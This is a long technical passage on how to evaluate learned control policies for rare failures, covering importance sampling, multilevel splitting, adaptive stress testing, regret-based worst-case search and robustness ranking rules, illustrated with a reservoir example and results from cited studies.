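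Innes and Ramamoorthy trained the adaptive proposal with ten rounds of the cross-entropy method, using 100 runs in each. In these rounds they raised the weights to a power below 1 so that a few runs would not dominate the training, but they used the full weights for the final estimate. Over ten repetitions the standard error was $3.8 \times 10^{-15}$, about three quarters of the estimate, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain. The estimate also assumes that misses in successive images are independent once the vehicle's position, type and occlusion are known. If glare hides a car for a whole second, the real probability could be much higher.

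### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no weights. It divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If $g$ measures how severe a rollout is, and failure means that $g$ exceeds $\gamma_K$, then for rising levels $\gamma_1 < \dots < \gamma_K$

$$P(g > \gamma_K) = P(g > \gamma_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(g > \gamma_k \mid g > \gamma_{k-1}).$$

For a reservoir, the levels could be 50% full, 30%, 20% and so on down to empty. The evaluator saves the state of every rollout that falls below 50%, restarts many copies from these states with new random weather, and counts how many fall below 30%. If there are six steps, each with a probability of 10%, the failure probability is one in a million. With 1,000 effectively independent runs per step, the estimate takes 6,000 runs and has a relative error of about 23%. Plain simulation would need over 18 million runs for the same accuracy.

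Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, describe a related version that creates new runs by randomly changing those that reached the last level. They caution that its accuracy depends on how much the new runs differ from the old ones. Splitting also needs a failure that builds up gradually, unlike a sudden pipe burst, which has no intermediate levels. Copies of the driest runs also will not reveal that the policy floods the town in a wet year.

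### Confident estimates that are too low

A proposal distribution that covers only one of several ways to fail can give an estimate that is wrong but looks precise. Arief and colleagues prove this for a case that translates easily to a reservoir. Suppose again that the year's inflow follows a standard normal distribution, and that the policy fails in a drought below −4 or a flood above 3.6. The true failure probability is about 0.019%, and floods account for five sixths of it. If an evaluator considers only drought and samples inflows around −4, 10,000 runs will give an estimate of about 0.0032%, with an apparent relative error of only 2%.

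The estimate is still correct on average, because a flood would receive a weight of more than a billion. But under this proposal a flood occurs about once in $10^{14}$ runs, so in practice the evaluator will always see the low figure, and more runs will only make it look more reliable.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tests a hand-written controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes for 20 time steps and fails about twice in 100,000 runs. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, which serves as the proposal distribution, to choose pushes that make the pendulum fall. Unlike adaptive stress testing, which searches for the single most likely failure, the method aims to reproduce failures in their natural proportions.

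The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. When the pushes could take any size, a single proposal learned to produce falls to only one side, and its estimates were on average 51% too low over ten repetitions. Their standard deviation was two percentage points, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error. With two proposals, one for each side, the average error fell to 10%. Plain simulation with the same number of runs, 50,000, was off by about 100% because it produced only about one failure.

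To combine several proposals, Corso and colleagues divide the original probability of each rollout by its average probability under all of them:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j(\tau)}.$$

Defensive importance sampling includes the original distribution among the proposals, which limits how large a weight can become. If a tenth of the runs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This did not improve the pendulum results, probably because the ordinary runs almost never contained a failure. It would not help in the reservoir example either, since 1,000 ordinary years would have only about a 15% chance of including a flood failure.

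The reference value for the pendulum came from five million plain runs. Only about 100 of them ended in failure, so the reference value has an error of roughly 10%, and the best methods were about as accurate as the experiment could measure. But the pendulum is a small problem. Corso and colleagues found in initial tests that their methods failed when the proposal had to choose many inputs at each step, as it would for a year of weather, prices and equipment failures at several sites.

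### Certifying an upper bound instead

To avoid underestimating the failure probability without noticing, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on it. They first collect examples of failures and safe runs with any sampler, such as the cross-entropy method or splitting. They then train a neural network to separate dangerous conditions from safe ones, and set the cutoff cautiously enough that the dangerous region contains every true failure. Finally, they use importance sampling to estimate the probability of this enlarged region. They sample from a mixture of proposals, with one centred on the most likely condition in each part of the region, so that they don't overlook any part.

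Importance sampling works reliably here because the learned region is known in full, unlike the true set of failures. If the network separates the conditions poorly, the region is too large and the bound is loose but still valid. The number of runs needed grows with a power of $\log(1/\mu)$ rather than with $1/\mu$. Going from a one-in-a-thousand to a one-in-a-million event doubles this logarithm, while plain simulation needs a thousand times as many runs.

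The guarantee assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a combination of conditions causes a failure, any combination at least as severe in every respect also causes one. Under this assumption, the method can rule out failures in conditions it has never simulated if they are milder in every respect than those of a run known to be safe.

A hand-written reservoir rule that delivers the full demand until the water runs out meets this assumption for shortages, because less inflow in any month can never leave more water in the reservoir. A learned policy may violate it. For example, if a network starts rationing only when the reservoir falls below 40%, the reservoir could run dry in a year when the spring level stops at 41%, but last through a slightly drier year in which rationing began in time. If the evaluator has simulated only the drier year, the method will count the milder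 one as safe, and the certified bound may be too low.

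## What does a deliberate search for damaging conditions show?

An evaluator can sample simulated years to estimate how often a bad one occurs, or search directly for a bad year to find out whether one exists within stated limits. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) separate these questions for ship control systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. *Falsification* looks for any conditions under which the system breaks a requirement, and *most-likely failure analysis* looks for the most probable such conditions. *Failure probability estimation* uses plain simulation or importance sampling to estimate how often failures occur. Falsification needs only limits on the conditions, while the other two also need a probability model.

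Suppose the limits for a reservoir allow each month's inflow to take one of five levels. A year then has $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, possible scenarios. If the policy fails only when eight particular months each have a particular level, random sampling will reveal the failure on average once in 390,625 runs. A search can be much faster because it uses the results of earlier runs. For example, it can try all five levels for one month, keep the level with the worst result, and move on to the next month, which takes 60 runs for the whole year. This works if results worsen gradually on the way to the failure. Otherwise the search can get stuck at a scenario that no change to a single month makes worse.

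Testing only the highest and lowest levels is faster still, but a learned policy may do worst somewhere in between. The earlier network's 40% rationing threshold let it run dry in one year but not in a slightly drier one. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) warns that a search confined to the corners of the permitted range can miss such failures.

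### Searching for regret instead of cost

A search for the highest cost tends to find disasters that no policy could have avoided. Suppose it considers two scenarios for the town's reservoir, with costs in millions:

| Scenario | Network's cost | Best reference policy's cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years with almost no rain | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| Dry spring that ends just above the rationing threshold | 50 | 20 | 30 |

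The town may decide to build a pipeline because of the rainless years, but those years are almost no help in judging the network, since every policy would have done about as badly. The dry spring is more useful because the network made a mistake then that a better policy would have avoided.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, built a program called REGUARD that searches for regret. In terms of costs, it looks for the scenario $e$ that maximises

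$$R(e) = C(\pi; e) - \min_{\pi' \in \Pi} C(\pi'; e), \qquad e \in \mathcal{E},$$

where $\pi$ is the learned policy, $\Pi$ a set of reference policies and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of feasible scenarios. A scenario is a whole sequence of conditions. The operator defines the feasible set with constraints such as a packet loss of at most 0.01%, a maximum bandwidth, or a limit on how fast capacity can change.

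The outer search is a reinforcement-learning agent. At each step it observes the state the learned policy has produced and chooses the next network condition. REGUARD runs the reference policies through the same conditions, each with its own queues and history, and takes the best result. The search agent's reward is the difference between that result and the learned policy's.

Hè and colleagues tested three learned controllers. Sage decides how fast a computer sends data, Park assigns incoming jobs to servers, and Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video. The table shows the mean performance gap between each controller and the best reference. Pensieve's gap is on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an increase of 1 means a tenfold larger gap.

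| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Strongest competing method | REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |
| Pensieve (log scale) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

For Sage and Pensieve, the strongest alternative to the deliberate search was random sampling over the full range of conditions, so Sage's weakness extends beyond one contrived sequence. After a sharp drop in bandwidth, Sage took about nine seconds to restore half of its previous sending window (the amount of data it allows in transit), while a conventional controller took 0.05 seconds.

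Park's failure is even more clearly a mistake. In REGUARD's scenarios, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle for 98% of its decisions.

The size of the regret depends on the reference policies. If they all share a weakness with the learned policy, the regret will be small and the search will miss that weakness. The references can also be unfairly strong. REGUARD picks the best one for each scenario, which an operator who has to choose in advance cannot do. Pensieve's reference is given the bandwidth for the next few pieces of video, so part of the gap between them comes from information Pensieve lacks, as with the perfect-foresight benchmark for reservoirs.

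Hè and colleagues prove that the regret of the scenario $\tilde e$ that the search returns satisfies

$$R(\tilde e) \ge \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta(e^\star).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the regret found by the outer search falls below the highest it could have found, and $\delta(e^\star)$ is how far the practical reference falls short of the best policy in $\Pi$ at the true worst scenario $e^\star$. If the search finds a regret of 30 million and these errors are at most 5 and 10 million, the true maximum regret is at most 45 million. But the theorem does not give values for these errors, and Hè and colleagues state that they do not prove that any particular learning algorithm achieves a small $\varepsilon$. Without those values, the search shows only that the maximum is at least 30 million.

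### Adaptive stress testing

Even with limits on the conditions searched, there may be too many possible failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that failures "can almost always be reached", since an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment. Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure.

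A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and the simulator returns the likelihood of each one. If disturbances are independent over time given the state, the likelihood of a run is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. The agent can maximise this product if it receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for each disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the usual reward at the end of a run, which is zero or a positive constant after a failure and $-d$ otherwise, where $d$ measures how far the run was from failing. The $-d$ penalty guides the agent towards failures before it has found any.

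Suppose a reservoir runs dry if its monthly inflows fall short by a total of six standard deviations over a year, and each month's inflow is independent and normally distributed. Either a single month at −6 or twelve months at −0.5 each would empty it. The second path has a likelihood about 15 million times higher, so adaptive stress testing will favour a long, mild drought over one extreme month.

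The answer depends on the probability model. If monthly inflows are independent, a shortfall of at least six standard deviations occurs in about 4% of years. If the correlation between consecutive months' inflows is 0.5 and decays geometrically as the months get further apart, it occurs in about 14%. A search that uses the independent model will underestimate the probability of long droughts.

The likelihood of a single path to failure also differs from the total probability of failure. Suppose a flood failure can happen along only one path, with a probability of one in a million, while a drought failure can happen along 10,000 paths, each with a probability of one in ten million. Adaptive stress testing would return the flood, although drought failures are a thousand times as likely overall.

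Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. This *differential* search resembles a search for regret relative to a single reference policy.

In the study by Sitorus and colleagues, the search agent steers several ships to make another ship's collision-avoidance system fail. The agent cannot see that system's internal state, so it uses a neural network that stores information from past observations. Its reward discourages abrupt changes of course, which would produce collisions that no real crew would cause. A search agent trained against one version of the system could also be used to test another.

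### Disturbances that build up over time

A search may also tamper with what the policy observes. If a reservoir's level gauge has independent errors each day, they partly cancel out, but a slowly drifting gauge can mislead the policy for months. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study such *temporally coupled* disturbances. With $p_t$ for the error at step $t$, they require

$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|.$$

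The error can change only gradually at first, but a larger error allows a larger change at the next step. If the limit on the change starts at 1 cm and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the gauge error can grow from 1 cm to 2.5 cm and then to 5.25 cm. A separate limit on the size of the error stays fixed.

The researchers trained simulated robots in several ways and then attacked their observations. The table gives the mean safety cost on one task, in which a ball must move fast without crossing a boundary. The "action" attack alters observations to change the policy's action as much as possible, and the "cost" attack alters them to raise the policy's expected safety cost.

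| Training | No attack | Random | Action | Cost | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 4.6 | 5.2 | 49.0 | 10.6 | 241.5 |
| Trained against the cost attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 29.3 |
| TCRL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

All the attacks had the same limit on the size of the error, and the coupled attack also had the limit on changes, so the other attacks could have used any sequence of errors that it used. They did less damage to the first two policies because they searched for something else or searched less well. An evaluator who relied on them would have underestimated the worst case for those policies severalfold.

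The coupled attack is not reliably the worst either. On all four tasks in the study, the policy trained with TCRL had a higher safety cost under the cost attack than under the coupled attack. The coupled attack was also meant to reduce the reward, but this policy earned more under it than under no attack. The policy's low cost under the coupled attack is therefore weak evidence that no damaging sequence exists.

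### The worst long-run average over a set of models

An evaluator finds a policy's robust average cost by searching over models of how the system behaves, instead of over individual scenarios. An operator could then choose the policy with the lowest robust average cost, a rule called maximin.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) considers three kinds of sets of transition probabilities around a *nominal* simulator. In a contamination set, the next state follows the simulator with probability $1-\delta$ and can be anything with probability $\delta$. A total-variation set allows a share $\delta$ of the probability to move to other states. In a Wasserstein set, the limit also depends on how far the probability moves, so a jump from a full reservoir to an empty one uses more of the allowance than a small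 drop.

Suppose reservoir policies A and B face only ordinary years and drought years, and the simulator gives a drought a probability of 1%. With $\delta$ at 2%, the worst model in the contamination set gives a drought a probability of 0.98 × 1% + 2% = 2.98%. Under that model, the average cost rises from 110 to 129.8 for A and from 110.4 to 111.2 for B.

With many states, the evaluator has to solve an equation. If $c(s)$ is the policy's cost in state $s$, it reads

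$$V(s) = c(s) - g + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the permitted probabilities of the next state, $V(s)$ is the relative future cost of being in $s$, and $g$ is the robust average cost. An algorithm starts with a guess for $V$, repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side, and then estimates $g$. In problems that discount future costs, the discount makes errors shrink with each repetition. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal prove that errors also shrink without discounting if one measures them by the difference between their largest and smallest values across states.

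The evaluator can sample only from the nominal simulator, so it has to estimate the maximum over other models. For the total-variation and Wasserstein sets, an earlier unbiased estimator needed infinitely many samples on average. The new method limits the number of samples, which introduces a small bias. At a truncation level of 20, it needs an average of 22 samples per estimate, and its bias bound contains a factor of about 0.001.

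The total number of samples for an error of $\epsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{S A\, t_{\text{mix}}^2}{\epsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the time the system takes to forget its starting state, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which errors shrink at each repetition. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples, the same rate as for an ordinary average. Earlier work had shown only that such estimates converge eventually. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same dependence on $\epsilon$ for learning a policy with the best robust average.

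These results do not give the number of samples a real reservoir needs, because they omit constants and the other factors can be huge. The evaluation result also assumes that there are finitely many states and that every state remains reachable from every other under all the models, which excludes a plant that can break permanently. The sets are *rectangular*, meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. The worst model may therefore combine the driest plausible January with the driest plausible February, even if no climate produces both.

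### What a found failure proves

A single failure found by the search proves that the policy does not always keep the town supplied in the simulator under conditions within the limits. Anyone can check the failure by rerunning the stored scenario.

A deliberate search for damaging conditions does not usefully estimate how often the policy fails. If all 244 million scenarios in the monthly example were equally likely, finding one failure would show only that the probability of failure is at least one in 244 million. Finding many failures does not help, because a good search is designed to return to the conditions that cause them. If 900 of the last 1,000 runs failed, that rate would measure how well the search works. The evaluator can use the scenarios found by the search to design an importance-sampling proposal distribution and estimate the frequency separately.

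The failure may also exist only in the simulator. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that failures found in a simulator often do not carry over to the real system. Their method uses a few tests on the real system to correct the simulator's risk predictions, then chooses which scenarios to test next. Nobody can stage a drought to test a reservoir policy, so the evaluator could instead rerun the scenario in a more detailed simulator.

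### What a failed search proves

If a search finds no damaging conditions, the policy may be safe or the search may be poor. For Pensieve, three competing search methods found mean gaps of only 1.19 to 1.29 on the logarithmic scale, barely above the 1.09 under ordinary conditions, while random sampling found a gap hundreds of times larger. An operator who used any of the three methods would have concluded that Pensieve performs well under hard conditions.

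Similarly, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, an older method that explores a branching tree of possible disturbances. The "most likely failure" from the older search was therefore only the most likely one it had found.

If $N$ independent simulated years contain no failure, the yearly failure probability has an upper bound of about $3/N$. An adaptive search that finds no failure does not give even this bound, because its runs are not random draws from the distribution of years.

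According to Sitorus and colleagues, safety validation treats a system as safe if a finite search finds no failure or if the estimated failure probability is low enough. The first criterion is a rule for when to stop testing, and Sitorus and colleagues acknowledge that falsification does not prove correctness. Formal verification can prove that a model has no failures, but Lee and colleagues note that it has difficulty with large, complex systems.

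When there are few conditions to vary, a grid of every combination gives results that don't depend on the search method. The study of stunt manoeuvres ran a full grid of 1,152 trials to check its adaptive search. At a hundredth of a second per run, the reservoir's 244 million one-year scenarios would take about four weeks. A three-year drought has $5^{36}$ scenarios, too many for any computer to run, and even a full grid does not establish what happens at inflows between the five levels.

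Hè and colleagues turned REGUARD's scenarios into simple rules that correct a controller's action in risky states. After two rounds of searching and repair, the mean gap that REGUARD found in Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. This is good evidence that the repair removed the weaknesses REGUARD can find, but a different search might still find others. An evaluator can test a search by planting a known flaw in a copy of the policy and checking whether the search finds it.

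### Are such worst cases plausible?

Critics of worst-case searches object that any policy will fail if the limits are wide enough. REGUARD's results for Pensieve lend support to this objection. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve requested video at 4,300 kilobits per second over a link that carried only 1 kilobit per second. Even the lowest quality, 300 kilobits per second, would have taken 300 times as long to download as to watch. The regret was large because Pensieve's choice was far worse than the reference's, but no viewer would have waited for either. Measuring regret removes scenarios in which every policy does equally badly, but not implausible ones.

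An implausible scenario can reveal a flaw that also matters in other conditions. The correction rules learned from REGUARD's scenarios also reduced the controllers' gaps under ordinary conditions by 19% to 36%. Park should not leave fast servers idle under any workload, so its operator can fix that mistake without knowing how often the scenario occurs.

To judge how severe a worst case could be, it is better to base the search's limits on operating records, and these limits should cover combinations of conditions as well as single values. Suppose every calendar month has at some time brought only 30% of its normal inflow, but the driest year on record brought 55% of the normal annual total. Limits on single months alone would allow a year with 30% of normal inflow, far drier than any on record. Setting a minimum of 55% for the annual total rules out such a year, and limits on month-to-month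 changes can rule out implausible jumps.

The record may be too short to contain a severe drought, so the evaluator can repeat the search with lower and lower annual minimums. If the largest regret found stays near 12 million as the minimum falls to 45% of normal inflow, then jumps to 40 million at 40%, the operator can ask a hydrologist whether a year that dry is credible.

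## How should policies be ranked when the simulator may be wrong about bad years?

Sampling, extrapolation and deliberate search all examine the simulator's bad years, which may differ from the world's. If $\hat\mu_N$ is a policy's mean cost over $N$ simulated years, its error as an estimate of the real mean has two parts:

$$\hat\mu_N - \mu_{\text{real}} = (\hat\mu_N - \mu_{\text{sim}}) + (\mu_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{real}}).$$

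The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as the simulation gets longer. The second is the simulator's own error, which does not depend on $N$.

Suppose droughts strike the town once in 50 years, but the simulator produces one every 200 years. Policy A costs 100 in an ordinary year and 1,100 in a drought year, while policy B costs 110 and 150. A has the lower mean cost in the simulator (105 against 110.2), but B has the lower mean cost in the real world (110.8 against 120). The standard error of A's estimated advantage is about 2 after 1,000 simulated years and about 0.07 after a million, so a longer simulation makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. The distribution-free bounds described earlier can allow for such a mismatch, but only if the evaluator can put an upper limit on its size in advance.

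### Why simulators err most in the tail

Records contain few extreme years to fit. Suppose a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed one (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), with the same mean and standard deviation, fit 60 years of inflow equally well. Each predicts about 1.4 years in 60 with inflow more than two standard deviations below the mean. Inflow more than three standard deviations below the mean occurs in about one year in 740 under the normal distribution and one in 150 under the heavier-tailed one. Under either distribution, a 60-year record would probably contain no year that dry, so an engineer cannot tell from the record which is right.

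Simulators also often generate events independently when those events tend to occur together in reality. The 1-in-100-year drought and the 1-in-50-year pump failure from the earlier example coincide once in 5,000 years if they are independent. If heat and low water raise the chance of a pump failure in a drought year to one in five, they coincide once in 500 years. An engineer who checks the simulated droughts and pump failures separately against their records will not find this error.

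Engineers often simulate buildings using a *typical meteorological year*, an artificial year assembled from ordinary months of a long weather record. This works for estimating normal energy use, but by design it leaves out unusual heat waves and cold spells.

Climate change makes even a long historical record less useful, because the added years are the oldest and least relevant. *Solving the robustness puzzle*, a study of reservoir management by Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, describes reliance on historical climate and inflow records as inadequate for this reason.

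### Peak pricing in Quebec

A pricing programme run by the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec shows how far simulated results can be from real ones. From December to March, participating households pay less than usual for electricity, except during a limited number of peak events, when the price rises to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour. The utility announces each event a day ahead, so it must judge whether the next day's demand will be high enough to justify using one of the remaining events.

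Lesage-Landry, Pellerin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Scheduling Public Safety Power Shutoffs*, computed a policy for this problem with 25 events per winter. They used data from 2008 to 2018 to predict peak demand from the weather and the day of the week, and modelled the weather as a Markov chain, in which tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. They then used dynamic programming to compute a demand threshold for calling an event, which varies with the number of days and events left. The policy is fitted to past data, as a neural network policy would be.

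The baseline is a simple rule that calls an event when daily demand exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is the 25th-highest daily demand of each past winter, averaged across winters. The scores below give each policy's cost reduction as a percentage of the reduction achieved by picking the highest-demand days in hindsight.

| Test | Fitted policy | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 100 simulated winters | 98.0% | 85.9% |
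| Standard deviation across them | 1.67 points | 17.2 points |
| Real winter of 2018–2019 | 84.1% | 88.2% |
| Real winter of 2019–2020 | 78.6% | 35.3% |

The fitted policy scored far lower in both real winters than in simulation. None of the 100 simulated winters can have scored as low as 78.6%, because even one such score would have pushed the standard deviation above 1.9 points. An evaluator who relied on the policy's worst simulated winter would therefore still have been too optimistic about 2019–2020.

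The simple rule did better in 2018–2019. Lesage-Landry and colleagues explain that it can outperform their policy in particularly cold winters, which differ from the data used to build the policy. They suggest using more data and dividing the weather into more states.

The weather model may explain part of the gap, because it treats temperatures in Montréal and Québec City as independent, although the cities are only about 250 kilometres apart. If each city had severe cold on 5% of winter days, independent draws would produce severe cold in both on the same day about once in three winters, whereas a real cold spell usually covers both. The study does not measure how much this assumption contributed.

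Two winters are a very small test, but they favour the fitted policy, which scored 78.6% in its worse winter, compared with 35.3% for the simple rule in its worse winter. Percentages can mislead because a cold winter offers more savings, but the rule would have saved more money over the two winters only if the possible savings in the first had been more than ten times those in the second.

In one case from the same study, the simulation got the costs wrong but the ranking right. The study compared a simple rule with two policies for switching off power lines in California when the weather makes wildfires likely. With the real weather of 2020, all three had expected costs 41% to 51% above their simulated means. Their order was the same in simulation, in 2019 and in 2020. These tests used real weather but relied on the study's own model of fire risk and damage, so they checked only part of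 the simulator.

### Tests in unfamiliar weather and under changing demand

*One Agent per Zone* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) tests heating and cooling controllers for a simulated three-storey office. Its learned controller has 15 agents, one per zone, which learn how their zones respond and plan two hours ahead. The agents adapted to one typical New York year. The researchers then switched learning off and tested them on five versions of that year with random changes to temperature and humidity, and on a year from Arizona's hot climate. The other controllers are MADDPG, a deep reinforcement-learning method also trained on the typical year, a proactive rule that prepares the building before people arrive, and a reactive rule that only responds to current conditions.

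| Controller | Peak power, typical year (kW) | Mean peak, five altered years (kW) | Peak, hot climate (kW) | Comfort score, hot climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agents | 84.7 | 88.3 | 102.0 | 0.798 |
| MADDPG with power meters for each floor | 91.9 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 0.848 |
| Proactive rule | 92.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 | 0.884 |
| Reactive rule | 93.2 | 93.8 | 99.9 | 0.840 |

The learned agents had the lowest peak of these four controllers in the typical year and on average in the altered years. In the hot climate, they had the highest peak and the worst comfort. Further learning there raised comfort to 0.846 but also raised the peak to 115.6 kW.

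Even small changes to the weather can reverse a ranking. With one setting, the proactive rule peaked at only 82.8 kW in the typical year, below the learned agents' 84.7 kW, but its peak averaged 92.8 kW in the altered years. An annual peak is a single 15-minute value out of 35,040, and in the typical year this setting happened to avoid the usual peak on the hottest afternoon. Kasnesis and colleagues recommend testing on several altered years and comparing controllers year by year. When they did this, their agents had a lower peak than the standard proactive rule in only three of the five years, so they claim no robust advantage over it.

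The altered years show whether a controller depends on the details of one year, but they all use variations of New York weather with the same building and occupants. The Arizona stress test is much harder, but its conditions are not a forecast of a bad year in New York.

The inventory benchmark *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) varies demand instead of weather. It scores each policy by its profit as a share of what an oracle with knowledge of future demand would earn. Of its 22 main scenarios, 4 have stable demand and 10 have demand that changes for outside reasons, such as trends and sudden shocks. In the other 8, running out of stock drives customers away. Each period with a shortage lowers future demand by 10%, and demand takes about eleven periods without a shortage to recover.

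| Method | Stable demand | Changing demand | Demand that reacts to shortages | All 22 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger-B (imitates an expert) | 95% | 33% | 59% | 53% |
| PPO-Transformer (reinforcement learning) | 74% | 77% | 71% | 75% |
| Residual RL (learned corrections to a rule) | 87% | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| Stochastic programming, demand estimated from history | 92% | 61% | 58% | 66% |
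| Stochastic programming, given the demand model | 97% | 99% | 89% | 95% |

In a test with only stable demand, DAgger-B would have ranked well ahead of the other two learned policies, but it does much worse than either when demand changes. The comparison is uneven because PPO-Transformer receives information about current demand conditions that DAgger-B lacks, and its training included randomly varied demand. Its steady performance is therefore evidence for training on a range of demand patterns, but it does not show that the policy is robust to conditions unlike any in training.

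The last two rows show the effect of a wrong model more directly, because both use the same planning method. Compared with planning from the true demand model, planning from past demand loses only 5 points when demand is stable but 38 when it changes.

### Four ways to rank policies across possible worlds

An evaluator who doubts the simulator can run each policy in several *possible worlds*, meaning versions of the simulator with different assumptions about droughts, prices or demand. The results still have to be combined into a ranking. With $C_w(\pi)$ for the cost of policy $\pi$ in world $w$, four common rules each put the policy with the lowest value first:

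| Rule | Value to minimise |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\sum_w p_w\, C_w(\pi)$ |
| Maximin | $\max_w C_w(\pi)$ |
| Minimax regret | $\max_w \big[C_w(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} C_w(\pi')\big]$ |
| Optimism-pessimism | $\beta \min_w C_w(\pi) + (1-\beta)\max_w C_w(\pi)$ |

Expected cost needs a probability $p_w$ for each world. If these probabilities are unknown, one option is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all worlds as equally likely. The worst-world rule mentioned earlier is called maximin because, in problems with rewards, it maximises the minimum reward. Minimax regret ranks policies by their largest regret against the best available policy. Leonid Hurwicz's optimism-pessimism rule gives a chosen weight $\beta$ to the best outcome and the remaining weight to the worst.

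For policies A and B, first treat an ordinary year and a drought year as the two possible worlds. Maximin ranks B first, since its highest cost is 150 against 1,100. Minimax regret does too, because B's largest regret is 10, in an ordinary year, and A's is 950, in a drought. Under the optimism-pessimism rule, A ranks first only if

$$100\beta + 1100(1-\beta) < 110\beta + 150(1-\beta),$$

which requires $\beta$ above 950/960, or about 99%. This matches the earlier result that A has the lower mean cost only if droughts come less often than once in 96 years. With just two outcomes, the weight on the worst one works exactly like a drought probability. An evaluator who chooses an apparently balanced weight of 50% is ranking the policies as if every second year were a drought.

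The answer changes if the worlds are different drought frequencies and the costs are long-run averages:

| Drought frequency | A's average cost | B's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 200 years | 105 | 110.2 |
| Once in 100 years | 110 | 110.4 |
| Once in 50 years | 120 | 110.8 |

B still ranks first under maximin and minimax regret, and under expected cost if the three worlds are equally likely. But A now ranks first under the optimism-pessimism rule when $\beta$ is above 64%, because averaging has already reduced the effect of its drought losses. An evaluator who reports a weight should therefore also report whether it applies to single years or to averages.

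In the inventory results, different rules can rank different policies first. This comparison treats the three kinds of demand as the possible worlds and includes only the three learned policies. The best-case score ranks DAgger-B first, at 95%. Maximin ranks PPO-Transformer first because its lowest score is 71%, compared with 68% for Residual RL and 33% for DAgger-B. Minimax regret ranks Residual RL first, which is never more than 9 points behind the best of the three, while PPO-Transformer is 21 points behind with stable demand. Under the optimism-pessimism rule, PPO-Transformer ranks first when the weight on the best outcome is below 23%, Residual RL between 23% and 81%, and DAgger-B above 81%.

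Even the ranking by average depends on how the evaluator weights the scenarios. PPO-Transformer leads Residual RL by 75% to 73% when all 22 scenarios have equal weight, but Residual RL leads by 76% to 74% when the three kinds of demand have equal weight.

### Why the rules disagree

McPhail, Maier and colleagues explain such disagreements in *Robustness Metrics* (2018) by dividing each rule into three steps. The first step keeps the original costs, converts them to regrets, or records only whether each cost is acceptable. The second selects the worlds that count, such as the worst one or all of them. The third combines the selected values into a single number, for example by averaging them.

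Two rules tend to agree if their steps are similar, or if the same policies do well in most worlds. A policy that is cheaper than another in every world can never rank below it under any of the four rules, but it can rank lower on a measure of spread. For example, if a policy saves 50 in ordinary years and 1 in droughts compared with another, its costs vary more.

McPhail and colleagues tested their explanation on three water systems. In Adelaide, Australia, they compared 72 plans for new water supplies in 125 scenarios. For Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 release policies in 28 climate scenarios for the end of the century. These policies count as learned here because an evolutionary algorithm had fitted their parameters to the historical climate. For a hypothetical river modelled on a branch of the Rhine, they compared 11 flood-protection plans in 3,000 scenarios. The table shows the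 share of pairs of plans or policies that two rules rank in the same order. "Average" gives every world equal weight, and "best case" uses only each policy's best world.

| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Rhine, flood damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Maximin and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% |
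| Average and best case | 88% | 53% | 77% | 96% |

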